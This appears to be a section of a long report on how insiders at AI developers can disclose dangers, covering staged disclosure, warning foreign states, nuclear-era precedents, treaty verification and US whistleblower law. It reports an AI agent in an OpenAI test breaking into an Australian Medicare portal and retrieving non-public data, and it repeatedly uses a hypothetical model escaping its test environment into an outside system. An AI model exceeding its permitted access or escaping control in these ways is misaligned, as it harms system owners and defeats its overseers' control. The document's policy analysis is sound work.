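A warning like Coxon's proves very little about the danger. Giving up equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Most of those researchers had never seen inside a frontier developer, so Hubinger's number probably rests mainly on public arguments rather than secret test results. His remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is more informative, because he would know if it had one.

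Publicity can do some things that a confidential report cannot. A regulator who receives one person's account has to ask the company for other sources. Coxon's posts prompted colleagues to confirm or dispute them in public, and several confirmed them within days. Publicity also lets rival companies hear one another's fears. A chief executive who assumes that competitors will never slow down has a reason to keep going, and a private report to an agency doesn't change that assumption. Politicians respond to publicity as well. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for action within days, and that Andy Burnham told the British Parliament that AI posed risks to national security.

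But publicity can't force anyone to act. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement on voluntary steps that largely leaves the companies to police themselves. Publishing documents about a specific practice has worked better. OpenAI gave up its exit terms six days after Piper published them, because readers could see the clauses and the company could easily drop them. Coxon made a much larger request, asking an entire industry to slow down, and he had no document that would embarrass anyone into agreeing. The researcher in the running example has evidence of one event and one decision that the company could reverse, which is closer to the position of Piper's sources than to Coxon's.

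### Details that are dangerous to publish

True information can help people do harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard. In the running example the obvious hazard is the security flaw, but details of how the company trained the model might also help a competitor build another. Rivals can even learn that a capability is possible just by hearing that a model has it. This last risk matters less here, because the Hugging Face attack has already shown everyone that models can escape.

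Computer security researchers faced a similar problem and developed staged disclosure. They tell the maker of a faulty program first, set a deadline, and publish once the maker has fixed the flaw or run out of time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, companies would often delay the fix indefinitely. An AI insider can use the same method for a flaw that engineers can repair. It doesn't work for a biological weapon recipe that a model produced in testing, because engineers can't repair the human vulnerability that the weapon exploits. An insider should never publish such a recipe.

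When a model escapes, the public needs to know that it escaped, that managers knew and that training continued. It rarely needs to know how the model escaped, so an insider can usually withhold that. Daniel Ellsberg made a similar choice in 1971, when he withheld the volumes of the Pentagon Papers about peace negotiations from the newspapers.

Withholding the method makes the story harder to check, so going to a journalist is more useful than posting on X. A reporter can read the logs, show the relevant parts to an independent expert, ask the company for its side and print only the conclusion. Readers then have to trust the newspaper, but they no longer have to trust the researcher alone. But newsrooms are poor places to keep files that foreign spies want, and the insider can't control what an editor prints.

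### Suspicion about motives

Many people suspected that the alarm over Coxon's posts was marketing. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and frightening claims about a product also make it sound powerful. Ough describes a second suspicion, that the big developers want regulation so expensive that no smaller company could compete. Musk called the episode a "psy op". Parker Thayer, a researcher, found that accounts belonging to people who fear extinction from AI had spread the posts in the first minutes after they appeared, and linked those accounts to funding networks that include two Anthropic investors.

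Some of the coordination was real. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, which paddo reads as an ordinary press embargo. The timing fits awkwardly with Coxon's remark to ABC News that he hadn't been hoping for a big response. But planning publicity doesn't make a claim false, and the theories about motive conflict with each other. Thayer thought the aim was to regulate AI "into oblivion", which would ruin Anthropic's investors. Coxon's suggested temporary ban on improving models would also hurt Anthropic. Musk himself soon agreed that AI development should slow down.

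Insiders can reduce the suspicion by stating what they own. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), described social media users who wanted anyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience to reveal how many shares they hold and have sold. That request is reasonable and easy for an honest person to meet. Coxon had already given much of this information in his interview with Mills. Specific, checkable facts are an even better defence, because if an insider's documents are genuine, nobody needs to trust the insider's motives.

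### What companies may do in response

Joshua Achiam's prediction that companies would shut safety researchers out is harder to answer. In early October, OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. The three were safety researchers, and OpenAI did not say what the information was. According to 凤凰网, Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, still thought safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he argued that whether such a damaging step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved.

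A public warning gives a company little reason to restrict staff access, because it reveals nothing from confidential files. Publishing test results does give it a reason, and the researchers who stay may lose access to later results. Supporters of disclosure can reply that a company that hides test results from its safety staff makes its models more dangerous and its safety claims less believable. The Right to Warn letter also offers a way to avoid this conflict, in which companies build an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and outside experts, and staff use it before going to the press. Still, an insider should publish only what is important enough to justify the loss of access.

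### Going public in the running example

On this view, the researcher should disclose in stages:

1. Give the board and a government office the full account, including the method of escape, with a deadline of days for the company to pause training.
2. Make sure that someone tells the owner of the outside system quickly, so that the owner can look for damage and close the gap. If the company won't, the researcher should ask the government office to do it.
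3. If the deadline passes and training continues, go to a reporter who understands AI. Publish the date, the fact that the model reached an outside system, and the managers' decision and reasons.
4. Leave out the method of escape at least until engineers have fixed the flaw, and leave out the training methods altogether.

The researcher needs a lawyer before talking to a reporter, because the law protects disclosures to the press much less often than reports to officials. The researcher should also agree with the reporter in advance on what the article will omit, and should show the evidence to the reporter's expert rather than post the files online. If that expert finds that engineers closed the gap before training resumed, there may be no story, and the researcher should accept this.

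The article should lead with the escape rather than the researcher's estimate of extinction risk, which readers can't check and critics will attack first. The researcher should disclose any shares they hold and include the managers' best argument for continuing. Colleagues who saw the same results can then confirm or correct the account, as Hubinger and Marks did for Coxon.

A researcher who can't accept the legal risk could resign and publicly call for every developer to report escapes, without revealing that this one happened. That public warning would be safer, but the owner of the outside system wouldn't learn about the escape from it.

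## The case for telling international bodies or other states

The computer system that the model reached in the running example could be in any country. If it belongs to a hospital in Lyon or a bank in Nairobi, the people who depend on it did not elect the US government and have no say over the company. Supporters of international disclosure think these people have a claim to hear through authorities who can respond, and to hear sooner than they might from a newspaper story.

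People who favor telling international bodies or other states argue that the risk crosses borders. A model that escapes its developer's control can copy itself to a server in any country, and a contagious weapon designed with a model's help would spread between countries like any other disease. About one person in twenty-five lives in the United States, so the democratic argument for telling the U.S. government applies to only a small minority of the people at risk. No other government represents everyone either, so proponents prefer an international body. A foreign state is their second choice, except when its own people or systems are in danger.

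### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an AI agent, as an internal test, to find out how much Australia spends on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal and wrote a small test file to the server. Investigators found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

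Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days between the break-in and the first warning to Australia. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 30 to tell anyone in Australia. It sent the warning by email, at 2.42am Australian time, to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Stone notes that OpenAI knew whom to call, because it employed lobbyists in Australia and had been in regular contact with ministers' offices.

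In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had entered Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of the disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly.

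OpenAI did not notice the break-in for the first 54 days, so an insider probably had nothing to report. The next 30 days matter more, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident and so at least a few employees knew that a foreign government's server was vulnerable. One phone call could have let Australian officials fix it a month earlier. There is no public evidence that any employee wanted to make that call. Telling US officials instead would have been a poor substitute, because they are not responsible for repairing Australian servers and might not have passed the message on.

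### Loyalty to humanity

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, made the best-known moral argument for this view. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he observed that people are already loyal to a family, a profession and a nation at once, and that the wider loyalties extend the narrower ones without replacing them. He thought the wider group takes precedence because it can give all its members greater security. Since nuclear weapons had endangered the whole species, he argued, people needed to develop a "loyalty to mankind" above loyalty to the nation.

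Humanity is a group of people, so it meets Uys and Senekal's test for something a person can be loyal to. Rotblat's claim that loyalty to humanity takes precedence is harder to accept, because humanity can't protect its members as a nation does, for example by providing unemployment pay to a researcher who loses a job for warning the world. But the case for international disclosure requires only that a researcher owes something to people abroad, even if humanity doesn't always come first. In cases like the Medicare portal, warning them would have required almost no sacrifice from the researcher's fellow citizens.

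Rotblat left the Manhattan Project quietly during the war. He had joined the US-led programme to build the bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one first. By his 1985 account, the project's director, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner in 1944 that its main purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its own bomb programme, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but they let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and he complied.

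Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in 1944 did not slow the project, and the public learned nothing from it. He later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. He followed his conscience without revealing secrets, but people who think an insider must try to prevent harm will find his silence in 1944 hard to defend.

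### Fuchs, Hall and Vanunu

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall worked at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, and each gave the Soviet Union secrets without knowing about the other. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain. In his 1950 confession, he said he had completely trusted Soviet policy and had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death. By mid-1945 he had handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Hall was about 19 when he approached Soviet agents in 1944. He said much later that he had feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on the bomb if a depression followed the war.

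A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, and he served nine. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the evidence against him came from decoded Soviet cables that the US government wanted to keep secret, so prosecutors never charged him. In the 1990s Hall conceded that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using a design closely copied from the American one. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. A US congressional committee said in 1951 that the gain was at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which allows for a slightly larger gain. The gain was probably not much larger than that, because Soviet physicists had a lighter and more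 powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, and because the programme was short of uranium, which espionage could not supply.

Defenders of the two men say that ending the American monopoly made another nuclear attack less likely. Critics answer that it gave Stalin the bomb before the Korean War and may have made him bolder. Nobody can test either claim. The more useful lesson for an AI insider is that the two men helped one government build the bomb rather than warning anyone about its danger. They had to trust that government to behave well with it, and Hall himself later thought his trust had been misplaced.

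Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, opposed nuclear weapons and thought that Israelis and the rest of the world should know that Israel had them. He secretly photographed the plant before leaving his job, and in 1986 he took the pictures to the Sunday Times in London. While the newspaper's experts were checking his story, an Israeli agent persuaded him to fly to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and shipped him to Israel. The article appeared five days after the abduction. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

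The article left little doubt that Israel had a substantial nuclear arsenal, and because everyone could read it, no single state gained an advantage. But the world could do very little with the information. International inspectors had no right to enter the weapons plant at Dimona because Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Israel kept its weapons and still neither confirms nor denies having them.

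Rotblat cited both Vanunu and the Rosenbergs, an American couple the US executed in 1953 for passing secrets to the Soviet Union, as people punished for putting humanity above national law. Grouping them weakens his argument, because Vanunu informed the public of every country while Julius Rosenberg helped one military power against another. A person can pass secrets to another state out of concern for humanity, as Hall perhaps did, but this serves humanity only if that state happens to deserve the help.

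### Societal verification

Rotblat wanted to give people like Vanunu a lawful recipient for their disclosures. He defined societal verification as checking compliance with a treaty by non-technological means, with the help of the whole community. The treaty he had in mind would abolish nuclear weapons. He wrote that inspectors and instruments that catch 90% to 95% of violations are good enough for most weapons, but a state hiding even a few nuclear bombs could blackmail everyone else. He therefore argued that the treaty should oblige each country to pass laws giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority, even where doing so had previously been treason.

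The proposal had a long history. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had suggested in *World Peace Through World Law* that a United Nations inspection service reward informants and arrange asylum for them and their families. In 1961 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information turned out to be wrong. Rotblat doubted that large rewards were wise, because they might encourage false reports, and he preferred to rely on people's sense of duty.

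Rotblat also had some evidence that people would cooperate. In a 1958 poll across six countries, at least half of the respondents in each said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84% against 69% for everyone else. The poll is weak evidence, since telling a pollster is much easier than telling an inspector, and all six countries were democracies. Rotblat accepted that reporting would be harder under a dictatorship, but argued that a dictator who refused to join the treaty would reveal his intentions. One who joined would have to let the authority open offices in his country, and a few honest reports to them would then be enough to start an investigation.

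### Whistleblowers in an AI agreement

No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, but researchers have worked out how states might check compliance with one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford, explains that countries may refuse to restrain their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same, yet neither side wants to expose its most important secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), the group's main study, examines several possible agreements. It makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, according to IAPS, a think tank whose researchers contributed to the study.

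*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) describes why a state might cheat on an agreement to slow AI development. It could sign, let its rivals slow down, and secretly carry on without giving anything up. An international whistleblower programme would make cheating less attractive by making discovery more likely.

Most proposals for detecting violations of international AI agreements rely on monitoring the specialised chips that train AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. All three need more research before states could trust them. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence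 work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that states could set up a whistleblower programme in less than a year.

Insiders could also reveal things that the technical methods might miss. Chip monitors can record what a data centre did, but engineers might design the work to fool them, and those engineers would know. A hidden data centre has no monitors, but the people who built it, supply its electricity or pay its bills could report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that AI research, unlike training a large model, needs relatively few chips and leaves little physical trace. If an agreement restricted research, the researchers might be the only good source of evidence of violations.

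Baker and colleagues suggest a procedure designed for employees whose own government may be watching them:

1. The state regularly sends relevant employees to an office that foreign inspectors guard. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a long visit doesn't give a whistleblower away.
2. Each employee reads what the company has declared about the employee's own work. A representative of each side watches over the computer, but neither can see the screen.
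3. The employee tells the inspectors in private if a declaration is false, in enough detail for them to investigate. Employees may not hand over models, data or code.

The inspectors then need a way to follow up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let them inspect a suspected site based on credible information. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests having an international judge, agreed to by the host country, issue search warrants.

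The office visits also settle a disagreement about anonymity. Rotblat wanted the authority to ignore anonymous reports, because a government could discredit the system by flooding it with hoaxes. Beri and Baker want to allow anonymous reports, because fear of retaliation deters whistleblowers. Inspectors who meet an employee in a private room know who is speaking and can judge their credibility, while the employee's government does not know who spoke.

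Beri and Baker base their proposed rewards on those of US financial regulators, which pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. They suggest a higher share for AI because insiders may be giving up very lucrative careers. The reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and its employee could arrange a violation and split the profit. This limit is harder to apply to states than to companies, since an international body may have no way to fine a government. Szilard's scheme has the same problem, because a government caught cheating on a treaty may not pay the resulting bill.

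Someone living under a hostile government would need protection as well as money. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends asylum guarantees that cover the whistleblower's family. Beri and Baker propose witness protection for people facing violence, and S visas, which the United States gives to foreigners who help its law enforcement. The Chinese government would probably see a Chinese engineer with an S visa as a defector. Asylum in a neutral country, on terms both governments had accepted beforehand, would look less like recruitment. The draft treaty would also void any contract that prohibited a protected disclosure.

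Such a programme depends on enough people knowing the secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini named 1,254. A state could avoid being reported by using a small, loyal team and watching it closely, so Baker and colleagues call the method's effectiveness unclear. They also expect AI to do more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to report anything. They suggest training the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but inspectors would then have to check that nobody had trained this behaviour out.

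The draft treaty would protect the researcher in the running example if the escape posed "a serious risk of human extinction", even if the company had broken no rule. One escape from a test environment probably doesn't meet that standard, but a researcher who believed in good faith that it was an early sign of something worse could argue that it does.

### What exists in late 2026

An insider today has none of these arrangements. A recipient is useful only if it can take a confidential report, protect the person who made it, and act on it.

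| Body | Takes reports from insiders? | Protects them? | Can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | No dedicated channel | No | Publishes assessments of the evidence |
| UN human rights experts | Yes, about violations of rights | Can only appeal on their behalf | Can write to governments and companies |
| Network of national AI institutes | No | No | Compares methods of testing models |
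| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development | No; developers report on themselves | No | Publishes the developers' reports |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Only on nuclear matters | No | Inspects nuclear sites |
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes | Depends on EU law | Can demand information from developers and fine them |

The European Union's AI Office comes closest, and it acts for 27 countries. But its powers mainly cover models that companies offer in the EU, and the model in the running example is unreleased.

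The IAEA is the model for many proposals for an international AI agency. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reviews its methods one at a time to see which could inform AI verification. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. They oppose letting an international agency do its own spying, because that would expose states to new risks. An AI agency would therefore rely heavily on what governments and insiders chose to tell it.

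Another state is a more practical recipient for some purposes. Australia and Britain, for example, have public institutes whose staff could understand a test result. Neither government can order a US company to stop training or prevent it from firing the insider, but both can secure their own systems and raise the matter with the US government.

### Spying and one-sided openness

Many people will see this as espionage. A foreign ministry can use a confidential file however it likes, whatever the sender intended, and telling foreign officials can be a crime even when the motive is good. The best reply is that it depends on what the insider discloses. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design it could build, whereas an OpenAI employee who had called the Australian government in August would have given it the address of Australia's own broken server. That reply covers warnings to victims, but not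 a general report that a US company has a model able to break out of closed networks, because a foreign intelligence service would very much like to have such a report.

Passing on a capability is more dangerous with AI than it was with the atomic bomb. Soviet scientists who had Fuchs's description still needed uranium, reactors and several years. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable chips can run it almost at once. An international body would not remove this risk, because its staff may still be loyal to the member states they come from. US newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The ban on handing over models, data and code is therefore essential, and an insider should follow it with any foreign or international recipient, with or without a treaty.

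Critics also worry that most disclosures would come from open societies, and that closed ones would learn from them without giving anything back. A researcher in California who talks to foreigners risks their career and possibly prison, while one in an authoritarian state may also be risking their family's safety. Vanunu's case is a reason to doubt the widespread impression, described in *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control* (Al-Sayed, 2022), that greater transparency would almost surely make the world safe from nuclear danger.

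A treaty would resolve much of this objection, because each side would have to send its employees to the other's inspectors. Without one, an insider who discloses first can't make anyone in a rival state do the same. Some information does help everyone, however. If a Chinese developer learns how an American model escaped and fixes the same weakness in its own test environment, Americans are safer too. For now, the objection holds against giving a rival government confidential information about what a model can do, but it is much weaker against telling an affected country that someone has broken into one of its systems.

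### The running example across a border

The researcher should first find out who owns the system the model reached and where it is. If it is in another country, the owner and that country's cyber security agency need to know the date, the system's address, what the model did there and whether the weakness it used is still open. To repair the system, they may also need some details of how the model got in, but they need nothing else about the model.

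The company should send this warning, and the researcher should ask it to do so within a day or two. If it refuses or delays, the researcher should give the same facts to the US government and ask officials to pass them on. If nobody will confirm that the warning has gone out, this view supports contacting the affected country directly, once a lawyer has checked that doing so is legal. The researcher should tell US officials about this contact, because a secret approach to a foreign government is much harder to defend. The researcher should also telephone and get the name of the person who takes the report, since OpenAI's email to Australia sat unread for a day and a half.

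No international body can order the company to stop the training. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, the researcher could tell the AI Office, which would at least let European officials question the company before the launch. The researcher should not take the test results to a rival state in the hope that it will pressure Washington, because that would repeat Hall's gamble. If the outside system turns out to be in the United States, then on this view the researcher has little reason to contact a foreign government.

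## What United States law protects

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids. Congress has outlawed retaliation against whistleblowers one industry at a time, for example on the railways and in food processing, but it has not yet done so for AI. Insiders at AI developers must therefore rely on a mixture of state statutes, securities law and court decisions. A law protects the researcher in the running example only if it covers the researcher, the information they report and the recipient of the report. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so it makes sense to assume that the researcher works there.

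### SB 53, California's law for AI developers

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to companies that have begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

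SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a danger. Nobody yet knows how many people that includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Contractors get no protection. An early draft included them, but legislators removed them by amendment, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The researcher in the running example probably qualifies if reading safety tests is part of the job, but an engineer on a product team who happened to see the same results might not.

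A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk in three steps:

1. The risk must be foreseeable and material.
2. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage.
3. The harm must come about because a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, because it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or because it evades the control of its developer or user.

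The running example easily meets the third condition, since the model escaped its test environment and got into someone else's computer. The second is harder to meet. Nobody died, and the researcher would need reasonable cause to believe that the same model, or the one now in training, could do damage on that scale. This would be easier to argue if the researcher had watched the model break into a hospital network than if it had reached an empty test server. LawAI worries that insiders will keep quiet because they can't estimate the damage, and points out that a danger to 49 people doesn't count. The early draft set the threshold even higher, at 100 people.

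A covered employee may also report the company for breaking SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks. If managers ignored a step in that framework, the researcher would be reporting a breach of the law, which is much easier to show than a danger to 50 people.

However, the company probably had no duty to report the escape. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but not during a test designed to elicit the deception, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*.

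A covered employee may disclose to California's attorney general, a "federal authority", someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the term may exclude members of Congress. The law does not protect disclosures to the press.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the company must update the reporter every month on its investigation. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone the report accuses. This improves on a policy like OpenAI's, under which Compliance decides whether the board's safety committee hears about a concern. But a training run can finish within a quarter, so the researcher would still have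 to ask for a faster answer.

An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause" for their belief to win a retaliation case. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses them. LawAI notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

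If the company retaliates by dismissing the employee, the employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Meanwhile, the employee can ask a judge for a temporary order, perhaps to get the job back. The judge must consider whether the dismissal will frighten colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees.

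These are strong remedies for the employee, but the state's penalty is small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, whereas other breaches of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million.

### Other state laws and the trade-secret rule

California also has an older law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which covers employees in every industry. It protects them when they report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a public body that is holding an inquiry. They don't have to be "covered employees" under SB 53, and there is no minimum number of victims. LawAI calls it the most important existing protection for people at frontier developers in its guide for legislators. But it protects only reports of lawbreaking and doesn't cover contractors.

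The researcher could argue that the escape broke the law, because the model entered someone else's system without permission, which would be a crime if a person had done it deliberately. But computer-crime laws generally require intent, and nobody at the company intended the escape. The law protects an employee who is reasonably mistaken, so a researcher who took legal advice and honestly concluded that the company had committed an offence might have a case, though it would be risky to depend on it.

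The California attorney general runs a hotline under section 1102.5, and SB 53 lets covered employees use it too. LawAI criticises California's external channels for having no confidentiality requirement, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes one. The attorney general, or whichever agency takes the call, must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential, but only during the initial review.

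New York's general whistleblower law would suit the running example much better. It protects employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a supervisor or a public body, and serious danger to a single person can be enough. An employee who goes to a public body must normally have made a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, with exceptions for emergencies. Sayidali and colleagues say that states generally protect only reports of lawbreaking, and they treat New York as the sole exception. LawAI's guide describes a similar protection in Illinois, though neither law is much use to someone who works in San Francisco.

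A company that can't dismiss an insider may still sue them for revealing trade secrets. Revealing a trade secret without authority is illegal under state and federal law, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

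This immunity doesn't stop an employer from dismissing anyone. It also doesn't cover disclosures about dangers that break no law, so a researcher who gave officials details of the model's design purely as a safety warning could be sued. A covered employee could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation under SB 53. The simplest precaution is to describe what the model did and leave out how the company built it.

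### Securities law and stock-market listings

Securities law protects people who report that a company has misled its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report shareholder fraud and certain related offences. The protection covers reports to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor.

Congress and the courts have had to widen this protection. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026). Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's contractors in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014).

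Google DeepMind's staff already have this protection because Google's parent company is listed. Anthropic, which spent the autumn of 2026 preparing to list, would come under the same rules once its share registration took effect, but not merely by filing a draft prospectus.

Going public changes what a company's safety researchers can report, because a listed company must describe its major risks to investors and can break the law if the description is misleading. Suppose the company in the running example goes public and its prospectus says that its models have never left their test environments. The researcher's results would then be evidence of a false statement in a securities filing. If the prospectus instead warns that models may escape and cause harm, the researcher probably has nothing to report under securities law, however dangerous the model is, because that law protects investors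 rather than other people the model harms, such as the owner of the computer it broke into.

Staff at private companies have some protection too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids retaliation against people who report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and these can include fraud by private companies that sell shares. Employees who win can get double back pay. But in 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who told only a manager is not covered. Sarbanes-Oxley also makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for anyone to retaliate against a person who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence.

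### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, adopted under Dodd-Frank, forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule.

Most whistleblower laws help employees only after they have spoken up and the company has retaliated. Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC can penalise a company for having staff sign an agreement that would deter them from reporting to it, even if no one can show that the agreement silenced anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Sayidali and colleagues. One ended in an $18 million penalty against J.P. Morgan Securities, whose agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative.

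In July 2024, lawyers for OpenAI insiders invoked the rule in a letter to the SEC. They argued that the company's agreements broke securities law, in particular by making no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They also objected to terms that required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI, which had already dropped its non-disparagement terms, replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

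The SEC investigates in confidence and usually announces a case only when it brings one, so the public may not know what became of the letter. The rule gave OpenAI's insiders a regulator that could act on the contract itself, which no AI law did. But the rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities violations. A company could comply by adding one sentence to its confidentiality agreement, and the agreement could still deter a researcher from calling the Commerce Department about a dangerous model.

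### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The Senate bill is S.1792 and the House bill is H.R.3460. The act would be the first federal law written for insiders at AI companies, covering current and former employees and independent contractors.

The bill protects people who report an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that threatens national security or the public's health or safety. The second part is the relevant one for the running example, because the insider would not have to find a broken law or predict 50 casualties.

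Insiders could report to the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. They would only need to reasonably believe that they were reporting a violation. As in California, an employee who complained of retaliation would have to show that the report was a contributing factor in it.

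An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay, interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights. The bill would also block forced arbitration, in which an employment contract sends disputes to an arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is usually private, so other staff might never learn how the company had treated their colleague.

### The other federal proposals

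Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so senators often attach unrelated measures to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), for example, includes a forestry act and a water resources act.

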